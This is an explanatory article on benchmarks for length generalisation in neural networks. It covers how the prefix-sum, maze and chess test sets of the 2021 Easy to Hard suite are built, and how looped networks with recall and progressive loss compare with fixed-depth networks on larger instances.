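# Benchmarks for length generalisation in neural reasoning

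## What a test of length generalisation is

Length generalisation is the ability of a neural network trained on small problems to solve larger problems of the same kind. For example, a network trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits generalises in length if it can also add 60-digit numbers without further training. This ability is also called logical extrapolation or upwards generalisation. It matters because long problems are scarce, so a model must learn to solve them largely from short examples. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports few long instances in collections of formal proofs and worked mathematics solutions.

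A test of length generalisation gives a neural network the same task it trained on but at different sizes, whereas an ordinary test uses fresh examples of the kind it trained on. The training range is the span of sizes in the training data, and the test range is the span in the test, normally all above the training range. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, trains models on binary additions with fewer than 20 digits per number and tests them on 20 to 60 digits. The extrapolation factor is the test size divided by the largest training size, which in this example reaches a little over 3. Researchers can keep this factor fixed while varying the training length, to check that a result does not depend on one training length. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) used training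 lengths of 10, 20 and 40, always testing at three times the training length, and the same four of 25 combinations of model and task passed each time.

Reported factors vary widely. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports factors of 2 to 7 on arithmetic for transformers, the architecture of current language models. It counts a length as reached if the model gets more than 95% of instances entirely right. The paper's own system trained on additions of at most three digits and added correctly at 5,000 digits, a factor of nearly 1,700. However, its training data included every move that an expert procedure made, whereas most tests supply only questions and final answers.

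### Parity by hand

Parity clearly shows the difference between storing answers and having a method. The task is to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A variant, prefix sums modulo two, requires an answer at every position, which is the remainder when the sum of the bits so far is divided by two. The work for the input 1, 0, 1, 1 looks like this.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
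|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running sum modulo two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A lookup table with one entry for each possible string could supply the bottom row. It would need 16 entries for four-bit strings and about 4.3 billion for 32-bit strings. A complete 32-bit table would be correct for every 32-bit string but would have no entry for a 33-bit string.

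A procedure needs far less and does better. It starts with 0 in memory and reads the bits from left to right, flipping the memory at every 1, leaving it unchanged at every 0, and writing it down after each bit. If a fifth bit arrives and is another 1, the memory flips from 1 to 0 and the answer becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. None of these steps depends on the input's length, so the same procedure works for 512 bits. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) called parity trivial for a network with a running memory, which needs only an internal switch.

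No network of ordinary size stores the full table. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used 10,000 training strings of 32 bits, about two in every million that exist, so a network that does well on new 32-bit strings cannot be recalling them one by one. A smaller table is a more likely problem. A network could count the ones in a string, then look up whether that count is odd. A table with 33 entries, for counts from 0 to 32, covers all 4.3 billion strings but fails on longer strings with more than 32 ones. Anil and colleagues suspected something similar in the transformers they trained on parity.

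### Size, steps and difficulty

People in this field often use "longer", "larger" and "harder" interchangeably, but they can mean different things. Problem size is the measurable extent of an instance, such as the number of bits in a string, cells along a maze's side, or nodes in a graph. It doesn't depend on the observer, so a 512-bit string is always 16 times the size of a 32-bit one.

The task horizon is the number of successive steps a reference algorithm needs, each depending on the last. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) uses the term for the number of transitions between the starting state and the answer. The horizon depends on the algorithm. For a 512-bit parity problem, it is 512 if the algorithm reads the bits from left to right, but only nine if it combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. With the pairwise method, increasing the input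 sixteenfold, from 32 bits to 512, only raises the horizon from five to nine. Size is an even weaker guide to the horizon in mazes, because the start and goal can be close together in a large maze and far apart in a small one.

Anil and colleagues ran experiments that separated size from the number of steps. They gave transformers short computer programs, each line of which sets a variable to true or false, and asked for the value on the last line. The models could handle programs with more lines than they had trained on, provided that the longest chain of variables depending on one another stayed within the training range. For parity, the researchers fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and about as good as guessing outside it. The models failed when the number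 of times the answer flips left the training range. String length can't explain that failure because it never changed, and strictly the left-to-right horizon can't either, because the procedure reads 30 bits every time.

Difficulty as people experience it is a different quantity again. The third task of the 2021 suite consists of chess puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a rating that rises when players fail at it and falls when they succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on those rated above. A hard puzzle has the same 64 squares as an easy one, so there is no extrapolation factor to compute. Whether it has a longer horizon is unknown. The researchers assumed that higher-rated puzzles need more computation, but acknowledged that the ratings may be weak surrogates for algorithmic complexity. By the definition at the start of this section,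 the chess task does not test length generalisation, only something related to it.

### The networks and the scores

A fixed-depth network has a number of layers set before training, so it performs the same number of rounds of computation however large the instance is. A looped network applies one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass is an iteration. Since every iteration uses the same parameters, the number of iterations can be increased at test time. The looped networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues used for prefix sums have four layers in the block and four outside it, so ten iterations give a depth of 44 layers and twenty give 84.

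A classical recurrent network also reuses its parameters, but it does so along the input. It reads one symbol, updates a memory, and reads the next, so its computation automatically grows with the length of the string. (The 2021 papers confusingly call their looped networks "recurrent" too.) In a transformer, every position can draw on other positions through a mechanism called attention. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, explain that a recurrent network has only its current memory to work from, so it must update its running answer as each symbol arrives. A transformer can recompute the answer from the whole input, so it is under less pressure to learn the step-by-step rule. A standard transformer also has a fixed depth, though looped versions exist.

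Attention is largely insensitive to order, so most transformers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each symbol stands in the sequence. This signal can make a model fail a length test for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, saw accuracy near 0% on longer sequences in a convolutional network, and attributed it to position signals that the network had learned only for the training lengths. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, claim that any model that encodes absolute position is structurally unable to handle longer sequences. That looks too strong, because in *A Positional Realizability Theory* a small transformer with learned absolute positions kept a perfect score at three times the training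 length, on a task tied to the first position.

Chain of thought is another way to give a transformer more computation. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each symbol requires another pass through the layers. For the string above, the chain would be the running sums 1, 1, 0, 1.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of instances in which every output symbol is right, and per-position accuracy is the share of individual symbols that are right. A network that answers 1, 1, 0, 0 to the example scores 75% per position but 0% by exact match. Chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, also depends on the task. It is 50% when the answer is one parity bit, and one in 4.3 billion when the answer is a whole 32-bit string of running sums. An exact-match score of 25% on such strings is therefore far above chance, while 50% on single parity bits is no better than guessing.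 Averages can also mislead. Outside the training range, the parity models of Anil and colleagues tended to repeat one answer, so they scored close to 100% on some counts of ones and 0% on others, which averaged out to chance.

### Where the tests come from

Tests of length generalisation predate current architectures. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, trained a recurrent network on strings made of a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's. After training on runs of up to 10 letters, it could handle runs of 1,000 and more. Interest grew in the 2010s with networks built to learn algorithms. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained a network with an external memory to copy sequences of up to 20 items. When tested on 120 items, it made a few local errors and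 duplicated one item, which shifted everything after it. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained the Neural GPU, a looped network whose iterations grow with the input, to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and found no errors at 2,000 bits. Language-like tasks proved harder. Lake and Baroni (2017; conference version 2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump around left thrice" that a network must translate into actions. Their length split is based on the length of the output, since no command exceeds nine words. They trained on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48, of which the best network got 20.8% right. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, documented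 the 2021 suite, which combines prefix sums on strings of 16 to 512 bits with mazes and chess puzzles.

### From extrapolation to an algorithm

These tests attract attention partly because researchers take them to measure more than tolerance for long inputs. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka called generalisation well beyond the training range the hallmark of a learned program. Schwarzschild and colleagues hoped for networks that encode a scalable method rather than merely memorise a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) presents length generalisation as a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern.

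1. Memorised answers do not carry over to instances larger than any in training.
2. This network solves such instances.
3. So it is not relying on memorised answers.
4. A network that answers correctly across the test range without memorised answers must be following the algorithm for the task.
5. So this network has learned the algorithm.

The first premise is safe to assume if the extrapolation factor is large enough. Just past the training range, a network can still partly succeed by reusing familiar fragments. Lake and Baroni found that nearly all the partial success on SCAN's length split came from the shortest test sequences, on the commands most like those in training.

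The fourth premise is the weak one, because different procedures can agree on the whole test set and disagree elsewhere. The Neural GPU provided a documented example within a year. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained models that got more than 99% of random additions right at lengths far beyond training. The same models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. In random binary numbers, a carry travels k places with probability 2 to the power −k, which for 20 places is about one in a million. Even with 2,000-bit numbers, fewer than one random sum in 500 would contain such a carry, so random tests can hardly distinguish correct addition from addition that drops long carries.

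Better test inputs give stronger evidence of length generalisation. Papazov and colleagues first score their system on random pairs of numbers, then apply a stricter test using numbers that repeat a single digit, the sort of regular input on which Neural GPUs had failed. They accept that passing a finite test doesn't show that a network is exact at every length, and they turn to proofs for that.

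Larger instances sometimes reveal differences between procedures that look identical at the training size. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, and all of them learned to do it perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models stayed just as accurate and the accuracy of the rest collapsed, depending on the random starting weights. The models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly. The others could not, and they failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, so a well-chosen input of the training size would also have revealed the difference.

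Whether a model that passes such a test has learned "an algorithm" depends on what the term means. If any rule other than a table of answers counts, the conclusion follows easily but gives little assurance that the model will succeed at the next size up. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard: "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". Maze solvers that had extrapolated well in size did not meet it when other features of the mazes changed.

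Correct answers at every tested size also don't show that a network takes the expected steps. Liang and colleagues trained looped transformers to carry a running value through a series of multiplications, adding one each time and keeping the remainder after division by 50. Some models extrapolated even though most of the early running values were barely detectable inside them. The task allows this because different running values can lead to the same result. For example, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 and keeping the remainder gives 30, so a network doesn't need to distinguish 3 from 8 before that step.

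## How the prefix-sum, maze and chess test sets are made

Short programs generate the prefix-sum strings and the mazes in the 2021 suite, so researchers can produce as many as they like, at almost any size. The chess puzzles come from games that people played online. The Python package *Easy to Hard Data* includes all three test sets and the scripts that make the strings and mazes.

### Prefix sums

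To make a set of n-bit strings, Schwarzschild and colleagues draw a random whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and write it in binary with n digits, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each bit. They collect 10,000 distinct numbers and compute each string's running sum modulo two as its target.

The package offers every length from 16 to 64 bits, then 72, 128, 256 and 512. (That makes 53 lengths, although the documentation counts 52.) An earlier release of *Easy to Hard Data* stopped at 128 bits, four times the default training length of 32. The August 2021 release added the 256-bit and 512-bit sets, raising the maximum to 16 times the default training length.

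Very short strings are unusable because there are too few of them. Only 8,192 different 13-bit strings exist, so a set of 10,000 would contain repeats. A set of 14-bit strings could avoid repeats, but it would contain 61% of the 16,384 possible strings. Even at 16 bits, the shortest length in the package, the set contains 15% of all possible strings. A good score on new strings of the training length therefore means less at 16 bits than at 32, where the set contains a negligible share.

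The fair coin also affects what a test can detect. About half the bits in a random string are ones, so a 40-bit string usually has around 20, and only about one in 47,000 has more than 32. The hypothetical network that counts the ones and looks up the answer in a table for counts from 0 to 32 would therefore get almost every 40-bit string right, and 40 bits was the first longer length that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. A typical 512-bit string has about 256 ones, so the same network would fail on practically all strings of that length.

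### Mazes

Hill (2017), in *Making a maze*, published the program from which the researchers adapted their maze generator. It carves a maze out of a square lattice of nodes by randomised depth-first search:

1. Put a wall between every pair of neighbouring nodes and choose a node to start from.
2. Pick an unvisited neighbour at random, remove the wall in between and move there.
3. If no unvisited neighbour remains, step back along the path to the last node that has one.
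4. Stop when the path has reached every node.

The result is a spanning tree, a set of passages that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Exactly one route joins any two nodes, because a second route would form a loop.

The program then turns the tree into an image. Each node becomes a white cell, as does each passage between two nodes, and all other cells are black. A lattice with m nodes along a side has m − 1 gaps between them, so the maze has n = 2m − 1 cells along a side. A "9 by 9 maze" in the literature therefore has only 5 by 5 nodes, as Knutson and colleagues point out. Of its 81 cells, 25 are nodes and 24 are passages. The 32 black cells are 16 closed walls and 16 corner posts, which are black in every maze of this kind. The program draws each cell as a block of 2 by 2 pixels and adds a black border three pixels wide, so the image is 2n + 6 pixels along a side. It colours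 the start red and the end green.

| Nodes along a side | Cells along a side | Pixels along a side | Mazes in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 24 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| 7 | 13 | 32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| 17 | 33 | 72 | 1,000 test |
| 30 | 59 | 124 | 1,000 test |

The package also has training mazes with 11, 15 and 17 cells along a side, and test mazes at every odd size from 19 to 37. The method works for any odd size. Schwarzschild (2023) prints mazes with 201 and 801 cells along a side in his doctoral thesis, *Deep Thinking Systems*.

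Schwarzschild and colleagues label each maze by running a breadth-first search on the image. The search spreads out from the start one step at a time until it reaches the end, then traces the route back. There is only one route, so any correct search would give the same label, and swapping the start and end doesn't change it. The label is a black-and-white image the same size as the input, with the route in white.

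The extrapolation factor for mazes depends on whether one counts side length or nodes. The side grows from 9 to 59 cells, a factor of 6.6, while the number of nodes grows from 25 to 900, a factor of 36. Neither figure measures how much longer the routes get, because route length varies a lot among mazes of the same size. For example, *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a newer maze generator, shows a maze of 5 by 5 nodes whose start and end are next to each other in the lattice but separated by a wall. The only route between them takes 15 steps and passes through 16 of the 25 nodes. In another maze of the same size, the route between neighbouring nodes could be a single step. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that path lengths in their set are unevenly distributed, and they did nothing to even them out.

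They also left duplicates in, having found that these made up less than 0.5% of the mazes. Depth-first search makes repeats more likely than they would be if the 50,000 mazes were drawn evenly from the roughly 558 million spanning trees of a 5 by 5 lattice. It extends a path for as long as an unvisited neighbour remains, which favours long winding corridors and rules out many mazes with short side branches.

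When comparing results, it matters which release of the data each paper used. The earlier release had only "small" and "large" mazes, both as images of 32 by 32 pixels. The August 2021 release replaced them with mazes from a technique that guarantees a unique solution, which suggests that the older technique didn't. In their own experiments, the researchers padded every maze to 32 by 32 pixels, so a network trained on 9 by 9 mazes and tested on 13 by 13 mazes received images of the same size throughout.

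### Do all mazes start at a dead end?

Published accounts disagree about where the mazes start and end. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they choose the start and end nodes at random, and the 2023 thesis repeats this. Knutson and colleagues report that every start in the set is a dead end, a node with exactly one open neighbour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a dead-end rule to reproduce the set's distribution, but the two papers share several authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

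Chance can't explain the difference, because 50,000 random starts would not all be dead ends even if half of all nodes were. The two accounts are compatible only if the starts were chosen at random from the dead ends, which the dataset paper doesn't mention. Hill's program builds the maze without marking a start or an end, and Hill tells readers to put them wherever they want. Schwarzschild and colleagues must therefore have added any rule about end points when they adapted the program.

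The behaviour of trained networks supports the dead-end account. Knutson and colleagues tested a solver trained on the published 9 by 9 mazes. It was perfect on new mazes of that size with dead-end starts, but lost accuracy when starts could have several open neighbours, which would be odd if many of its training mazes had such starts. Someone rebuilding the set should still count the white cells around each red and green cell in the released images before settling on a rule.

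### Chess puzzles

Each puzzle shows a position from the middle of a real game and is meant to have one clearly best move. To find these positions, Lichess searched 200 million of its users' games with the chess engine Stockfish, examining about 40 million continuations for each candidate position. Lichess announced the collection in *New Puzzles are here!*, when it had 650,000 puzzles. Schwarzschild and colleagues downloaded it in April 2021, and their package contains about 1.5 million puzzles.

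The chess input is twelve 8 by 8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. The first six grids hold the pieces of the player whose turn it is. The label is another 8 by 8 grid, with 1s on the squares where the best move starts and ends. Both squares are marked the same way, but the starting square can be identified from the input because the player's own piece stands on it. A network gives each square a confidence score, and the two highest-scoring squares are its move.

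In the Lichess file, the first move listed for a puzzle is the opponent's mistake, which sets up the position to solve, and the solution starts with the second move. This can mislead anyone repeating the work. The person who started the Lichess forum thread *Am I missing something in the puzzles database* noticed that the first move was a blunder and concluded that the file contained no solutions.

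For convenience, the researchers left the information needed for castling and en passant out of the encoding. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and is legal only if neither has moved before. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opposing pawn advances two squares. Both depend on earlier moves, which the positions of the pieces don't show. The output also omits information about promotion, in which a pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into a piece of the player's choice. The two marked squares don't record which piece, so a network can score a point for a promotion without choosing the right one.

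The researchers sorted the puzzles by rating and used the easiest 600,000 for training, which put the cutoff at a rating of 1,385. The default test set is the next 100,000, and most puzzles above the cutoff are harder than these. Users can select a higher band, but a result on the default test set only shows that a network can solve puzzles slightly harder than those it trained on.

### What a chess rating measures

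Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, and updates both ratings with Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system used for rating chess players. In Elo's formula, ignoring draws, a player rated R beats an opponent rated P with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400)). By this formula, a player rated 1,385 would solve a puzzle at the 1,385 cut half the time, and a player rated 1,785 would solve it about 91% of the time. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is, so a puzzle's rating changes quickly at first and settles as attempts accumulate.

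The rating thus measures how often people fail, given how strong they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues assumed that it also tracks the amount of computation a puzzle needs, though they allowed that the link may be weak. The assumption has some support, since mates in one move tend to have low ratings and long puzzles high ones. But a human player has to find the whole sequence of moves, while the label contains only the first. A puzzle with an obvious first move and a difficult follow-up therefore has a high rating but is easy for the network. People also miss some moves because they look unnatural, and such moves don't necessarily take more computation to find.

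Puzzle ratings also change over time. The forum thread lists puzzle 00008 with a rating of 1,830 after 228 attempts, while *lichess puzzles*, another copy of the database, lists it at 1,913 after 6,230. In *Are Chess Improvers Causing a Lichess Tactic Rating Deflation?*, the chess author saychess found lower ratings on Lichess than in a copy downloaded in December 2021. Splitting today's database at 1,385 would therefore not reproduce the 2021 split, so a faithful comparison needs the original files.

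The database has grown a great deal, and the *Dataset Card for Lichess Puzzles* lists 5,423,662 puzzles as of October 7, 2025. Lichess now says the puzzles came from analysing 600 million games, which took more than 100 years of processor time. It still rates the puzzles with Glicko-2. *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a later collection of six datasets for testing language models, extends this approach to mathematics and programming problems by estimating their difficulty from the results of people and models.

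### Design choices behind the sets

The labels in each set come from an existing solver, which is a running sum for strings, a breadth-first search for mazes and an engine for chess. These solvers can easily label problems larger than anyone would want to solve by hand. The network is trained only on the final answers, not the solver's steps, so it can learn a different method. The string and maze labels are certain to be correct, but the chess labels are less certain because they come from a strong engine with a limited search.

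Requiring one correct answer per instance simplifies scoring, since a program only has to compare the output with the label, but it also restricts which instances the generator may produce. In a maze with loops, two routes can tie for shortest, and a comparison with one stored label would mark the other route wrong. Knutson and colleagues use such mazes and accept any shortest valid route. *reasoning gym*, a later library with more than 100 generated tasks, likewise uses programs to check solutions to puzzles with many correct answers, such as Rubik's Cube.

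In all three sets the output has the same height and width as the input, with one yes-or-no decision for each bit, pixel or square. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, can therefore process larger instances with the same parameters, and it doesn't have to decide how long its answer should be. In the maze and chess sets, however, most of the decisions are trivial. The image of a 9 by 9 maze has 576 pixels, and a route of 11 cells covers 44 of them, so an all-black answer is right on 92% of pixels. A blank answer to a chess puzzle is right on 62 of 64 squares. Per-position accuracy is close to useless here, so the researchers count an answer as correct only if all of it matches.

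Duplicates matter less than in an ordinary benchmark, since a 32-bit training string can't reappear among 512-bit test strings. Removing them mainly prevents an inflated score at the training size, which researchers need as a baseline.

### Later generators

Ivanitskiy and colleagues built the maze-dataset library because existing packages gave them little control over how mazes were generated. Users choose among several algorithms, including depth-first search and Wilson's algorithm, which draws every spanning tree with equal probability. Wilson's algorithm is slower, averaging 677 milliseconds per maze in the library's benchmarks, compared with 28 for depth-first search. Other settings limit the depth of the tree or forbid forks, and filters can discard mazes that lack a desired property. The library saves all these choices with the data, so later readers can tell exactly what distribution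 a network trained on.

The maze-dataset library can also reproduce the images of the 2021 set, including the width of the border, and can write the same maze as text for language models. It measures size by the number of nodes along a side, so a maze of size 5 in this library is a 9 by 9 maze in the older one. The default rule for end points also differs. According to the library's documentation, understanding-search's *docs for maze-dataset v1.4.2*, start and end must be different nodes, but neither has to be a dead end unless the user asks for it.

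The library adds loops through a setting called percolation. It first carves a tree by depth-first search, then opens each remaining wall with probability p. At p = 0 the maze has no loops, as in the 2021 set. A lattice with m nodes along a side has (m − 1)² walls left after the carving, and opening any of them adds a loop. With p = 0.1, a 5 by 5 lattice gains 1.6 loops on average, while a 30 by 30 lattice gains 84. Enlarging mazes at a fixed p therefore also adds loops, and researchers would have to lower p to keep the number steady. Loops also reduce the number of dead ends. Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that a maze with many open walls may have no valid start or end if these must be dead ends, and they give a formula for estimating how often generation will succeed.

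A program can vary the difficulty of Sudoku puzzles without changing the size of the grid. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, splits Sudoku puzzles by the number of backtracks a solver needs. The solver backtracks when a digit it guessed leads to a contradiction and it has to undo the guess. This count is closer to computational work than a chess rating is, and it doesn't drift, because the same program always returns the same number for the same puzzle. But a different solver that makes more deductions before guessing will backtrack less, and may rank the puzzles in a different order.

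Like the chess split, the Sudoku split tests harder problems of the same size, so it falls outside length generalisation as defined here. Labovich's results suggest that this distinction matters. He trained looped transformers on Sudoku, chess and prefix sums, and only the prefix-sum problems changed in size, from 32 bits to 512. Networks without recall, which see the original problem only once instead of at every iteration, scored 0% on prefix sums in every configuration but got some answers right on the other two tasks. Labovich attributes this to such a network being able to settle only into final states it learned in training, which remain partly useful for a harder puzzle on the same grid but largely fail to transfer to a longer string.

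## Fixed-depth and looped networks compared on larger instances

A looped network might beat a fixed-depth one on larger problems because its layers share parameters, or because it can run for longer at test time. Schwarzschild and colleagues designed their 2021 experiments to separate these two effects. They paired looped and fixed-depth convolutional networks with the same depth and filter size. Comparing the two at equal depth measures the effect of sharing parameters. Giving the looped network more iterations at test time then measures the effect of extra computation.

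### Equal depth, then extra iterations

Both kinds of network solved more than 99% of new 32-bit prefix-sum problems, the size used in training. On 40-bit strings, looped networks with 44 layers solved 31.0% and fixed-depth networks of the same depth solved 24.8%. The gap grew with depth, from under 3 percentage points at 40 layers, about the size of the standard error, to over 12 at 48. Sharing parameters helped, but neither kind of network solved 40-bit strings well.

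Extra iterations made a much larger difference. Looped networks got more than 90% of the longer strings right once they ran for more iterations than in training. A fixed-depth network can't be extended this way after training, because any added layer would have untrained parameters, so the researchers trained deeper ones from scratch, with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best scores were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings. Neither came from the deepest network, so adding more layers would probably not have helped.

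The maze results follow the same pattern. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, looped networks with 44 layers solved 29.7% of 13 by 13 mazes, while fixed-depth networks solved 22.5%. Looped networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of the larger mazes, and with five more iterations at test time, some of these networks solved more than 70%.

In chess, extra iterations brought modest gains. The looped networks solved more of the harder puzzles than the fixed-depth networks, but they also solved more new puzzles of the training difficulty (92% against 84%), so part of their advantage is unrelated to puzzle difficulty.

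### How far a bit can travel

Extra iterations help partly because they let information travel further along the input. A filter of width 3 computes the new value at each position from that position and its two neighbours, so one layer carries information one position in either direction. The last bit of a prefix-sum answer depends on the first bit of the input, so information in an n-bit string has to travel n − 1 positions, which takes at least n − 1 layers.

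In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) extended the test to 512 bits. Their looped networks have five layers in each iteration and four outside the loop, so a bit can travel 5k + 4 positions in k iterations. They trained with at most 30 iterations, which lets a bit travel 154 positions, more than enough for a 32-bit string. In a 512-bit string, the first bit has to travel 511 positions, which takes at least 102 iterations.

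With fewer iterations, the first input bit could not affect the network's last output bit, whatever the parameters. Flipping that input bit flips every bit of the correct answer, so the network could be entirely right on at most one of any two strings that differ only in their first bit, and therefore on at most half of all 512-bit strings.

Enough reach doesn't guarantee success, however. A 40-bit string needs only 39 layers, and every fixed-depth network in the 2021 comparison had at least 40, yet these networks failed on more than three quarters of the strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues also point out that a 68-layer fixed-depth network has exactly the same reach as a looped network after 16 iterations, but the looped networks still performed far better.

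Another of their experiments used dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they read, so that the networks could draw on a wider area of the maze without extra layers. At 36 layers, dilation raised the looped networks' score on 13 by 13 mazes from 23.0% to 50.5%, but the fixed-depth networks' score only from 17.7% to 26.5%. Information from farther away seems to help more when a network can apply the same step to it repeatedly.

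Solving a large maze takes many more iterations than passing information straight across its image. The image of a 59 by 59 maze is 124 pixels wide, and the 2022 network can pass information across it in 24 iterations, but the most accurate networks reached their peak accuracy after almost 1,000. This is probably because information about the route has to follow the corridors, and that path is much longer than the straight line between two points.

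### Overthinking and its two remedies

More iterations help only if they don't change an answer that is already correct. One maze solver in the 2021 experiments produced the correct route at its seventh iteration, kept it for one more, and then changed a few pixels. Bansal and colleagues called this overthinking. In their tests on 48-bit strings and 13 by 13 mazes, the accuracy of looped networks of the 2021 type rose to a peak and then collapsed as the iterations continued.

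They suspected two causes. The 2021 networks receive the problem only once, at the start, so damage to the internal state can also destroy their record of the problem. And a network always trained with the same number of iterations may learn behaviour that depends on the iteration number, such as an operation that works only at iteration five.

Recall addresses the loss of the problem. Let x be the problem, p the layer that turns it into an initial state, r the repeated block, and h the layers that turn the final state into an answer. Without recall, the network computes

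φ₀ = p(x), φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁), answer = h(φₘ)

where φₖ is the state after k iterations and m is the total number of iterations. With recall, the middle step becomes

φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x])

where the square brackets mean that the network stacks the state and the original problem together. An extra convolutional layer then brings the stack back to the size of the state. This is the fifth layer in the reach calculation above. The four-layer block itself is otherwise unchanged.

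The other remedy is a change to training, which Bansal and colleagues call progressive loss. A loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each batch of training problems, with m set to 30, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and a random number k between 1 and m − n.
2. Run the network for n iterations without recording the information needed to adjust its parameters.
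3. Continue for k more iterations, this time recording that information, and compare the output with the correct answer. The error is the progressive loss.
4. Run the network again from the start for all m iterations and compute the ordinary loss.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce (1 − α) times the ordinary loss plus α times the progressive loss.

The network therefore has to improve a partly finished solution when the iteration number doesn't determine how much work remains. The best weight α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. Starting from partly finished solutions improved accuracy on 512-bit strings. The average fell from 97.1% to 90.3% when Bansal and colleagues always set n to 0, so that training started from the beginning every time.

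### Sixteen times the training length

Bansal and colleagues tested each remedy alone and both together. The table gives average exact-match accuracy, in per cent, at the best number of iterations. The fixed-depth networks have as many layers as a looped network without recall applies in 30 iterations.

| Test set | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped, progressive loss | Recall | Recall, progressive loss |
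|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 27.2 | 94.6 | 97.7 | 99.97 | 99.96 |
| 512-bit strings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| 13 by 13 mazes | 38.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 59 by 59 mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 97.3 |
| Harder chess puzzles | 61.2 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

On the smaller test sets, a looped network without recall looks like a fairly good extrapolator. The larger sets show how little of that ability survives. At 512 bits, recall is responsible for almost the whole improvement, and the progressive loss mainly saves time: accuracy peaked after 237 iterations with it and 466 without. Both counts are well above the minimum of 102. (The text of the paper puts the networks without recall at no more than a handful of 512-bit strings, but with the progressive loss their average was 11.3%.)

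The progressive loss matters more in large mazes. On 59 by 59 mazes, it raised the average from 83% to 97% and reduced the reported uncertainty from 15 points to less than one. Bansal and colleagues also tested the network on 100 mazes of 201 by 201 cells. It solved 74% of them, and its wrong answers were close to correct. These runs took 2,000 iterations, equivalent to 10,004 layers, after training with no more than 30 iterations.

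A network that scores well at one maze size can still fail at a larger one. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers also tried a loss that gives later iterations more weight. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33 by 33 mazes, which are 3.7 times as wide as the training mazes, but none of the 59 by 59 mazes.

On chess, the two remedies together raised the plain looped network's peak accuracy by about four points. Either alone achieved most of this gain, so their effects largely overlap. Using both also kept accuracy steady, while the other looped networks became less accurate after about 70 iterations. Seven layers are enough to carry information across a chessboard, so limited reach can't be the obstacle here.

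The fixed-depth chess networks scored 83.2% on new puzzles of the training difficulty and 22 points lower on the harder puzzles. Looped networks with both remedies dropped about 11 points, from 94.2%. All of the networks did worse on still harder puzzles. The remedies helped there too, but only up to what Bansal and colleagues describe as an apparent ceiling, whose cause they left to future work.

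These averages exclude training runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training data, which were one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. The table therefore shows how well a successfully trained network extrapolates, but not how often training succeeds.

### Returning to the right answer

Ideally, a network that has solved a problem reaches a fixed point, an internal state that further iterations don't change. It could then run indefinitely without losing the answer. Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state changed at each iteration and found that the changes shrank in networks with recall but grew explosively in those without it.

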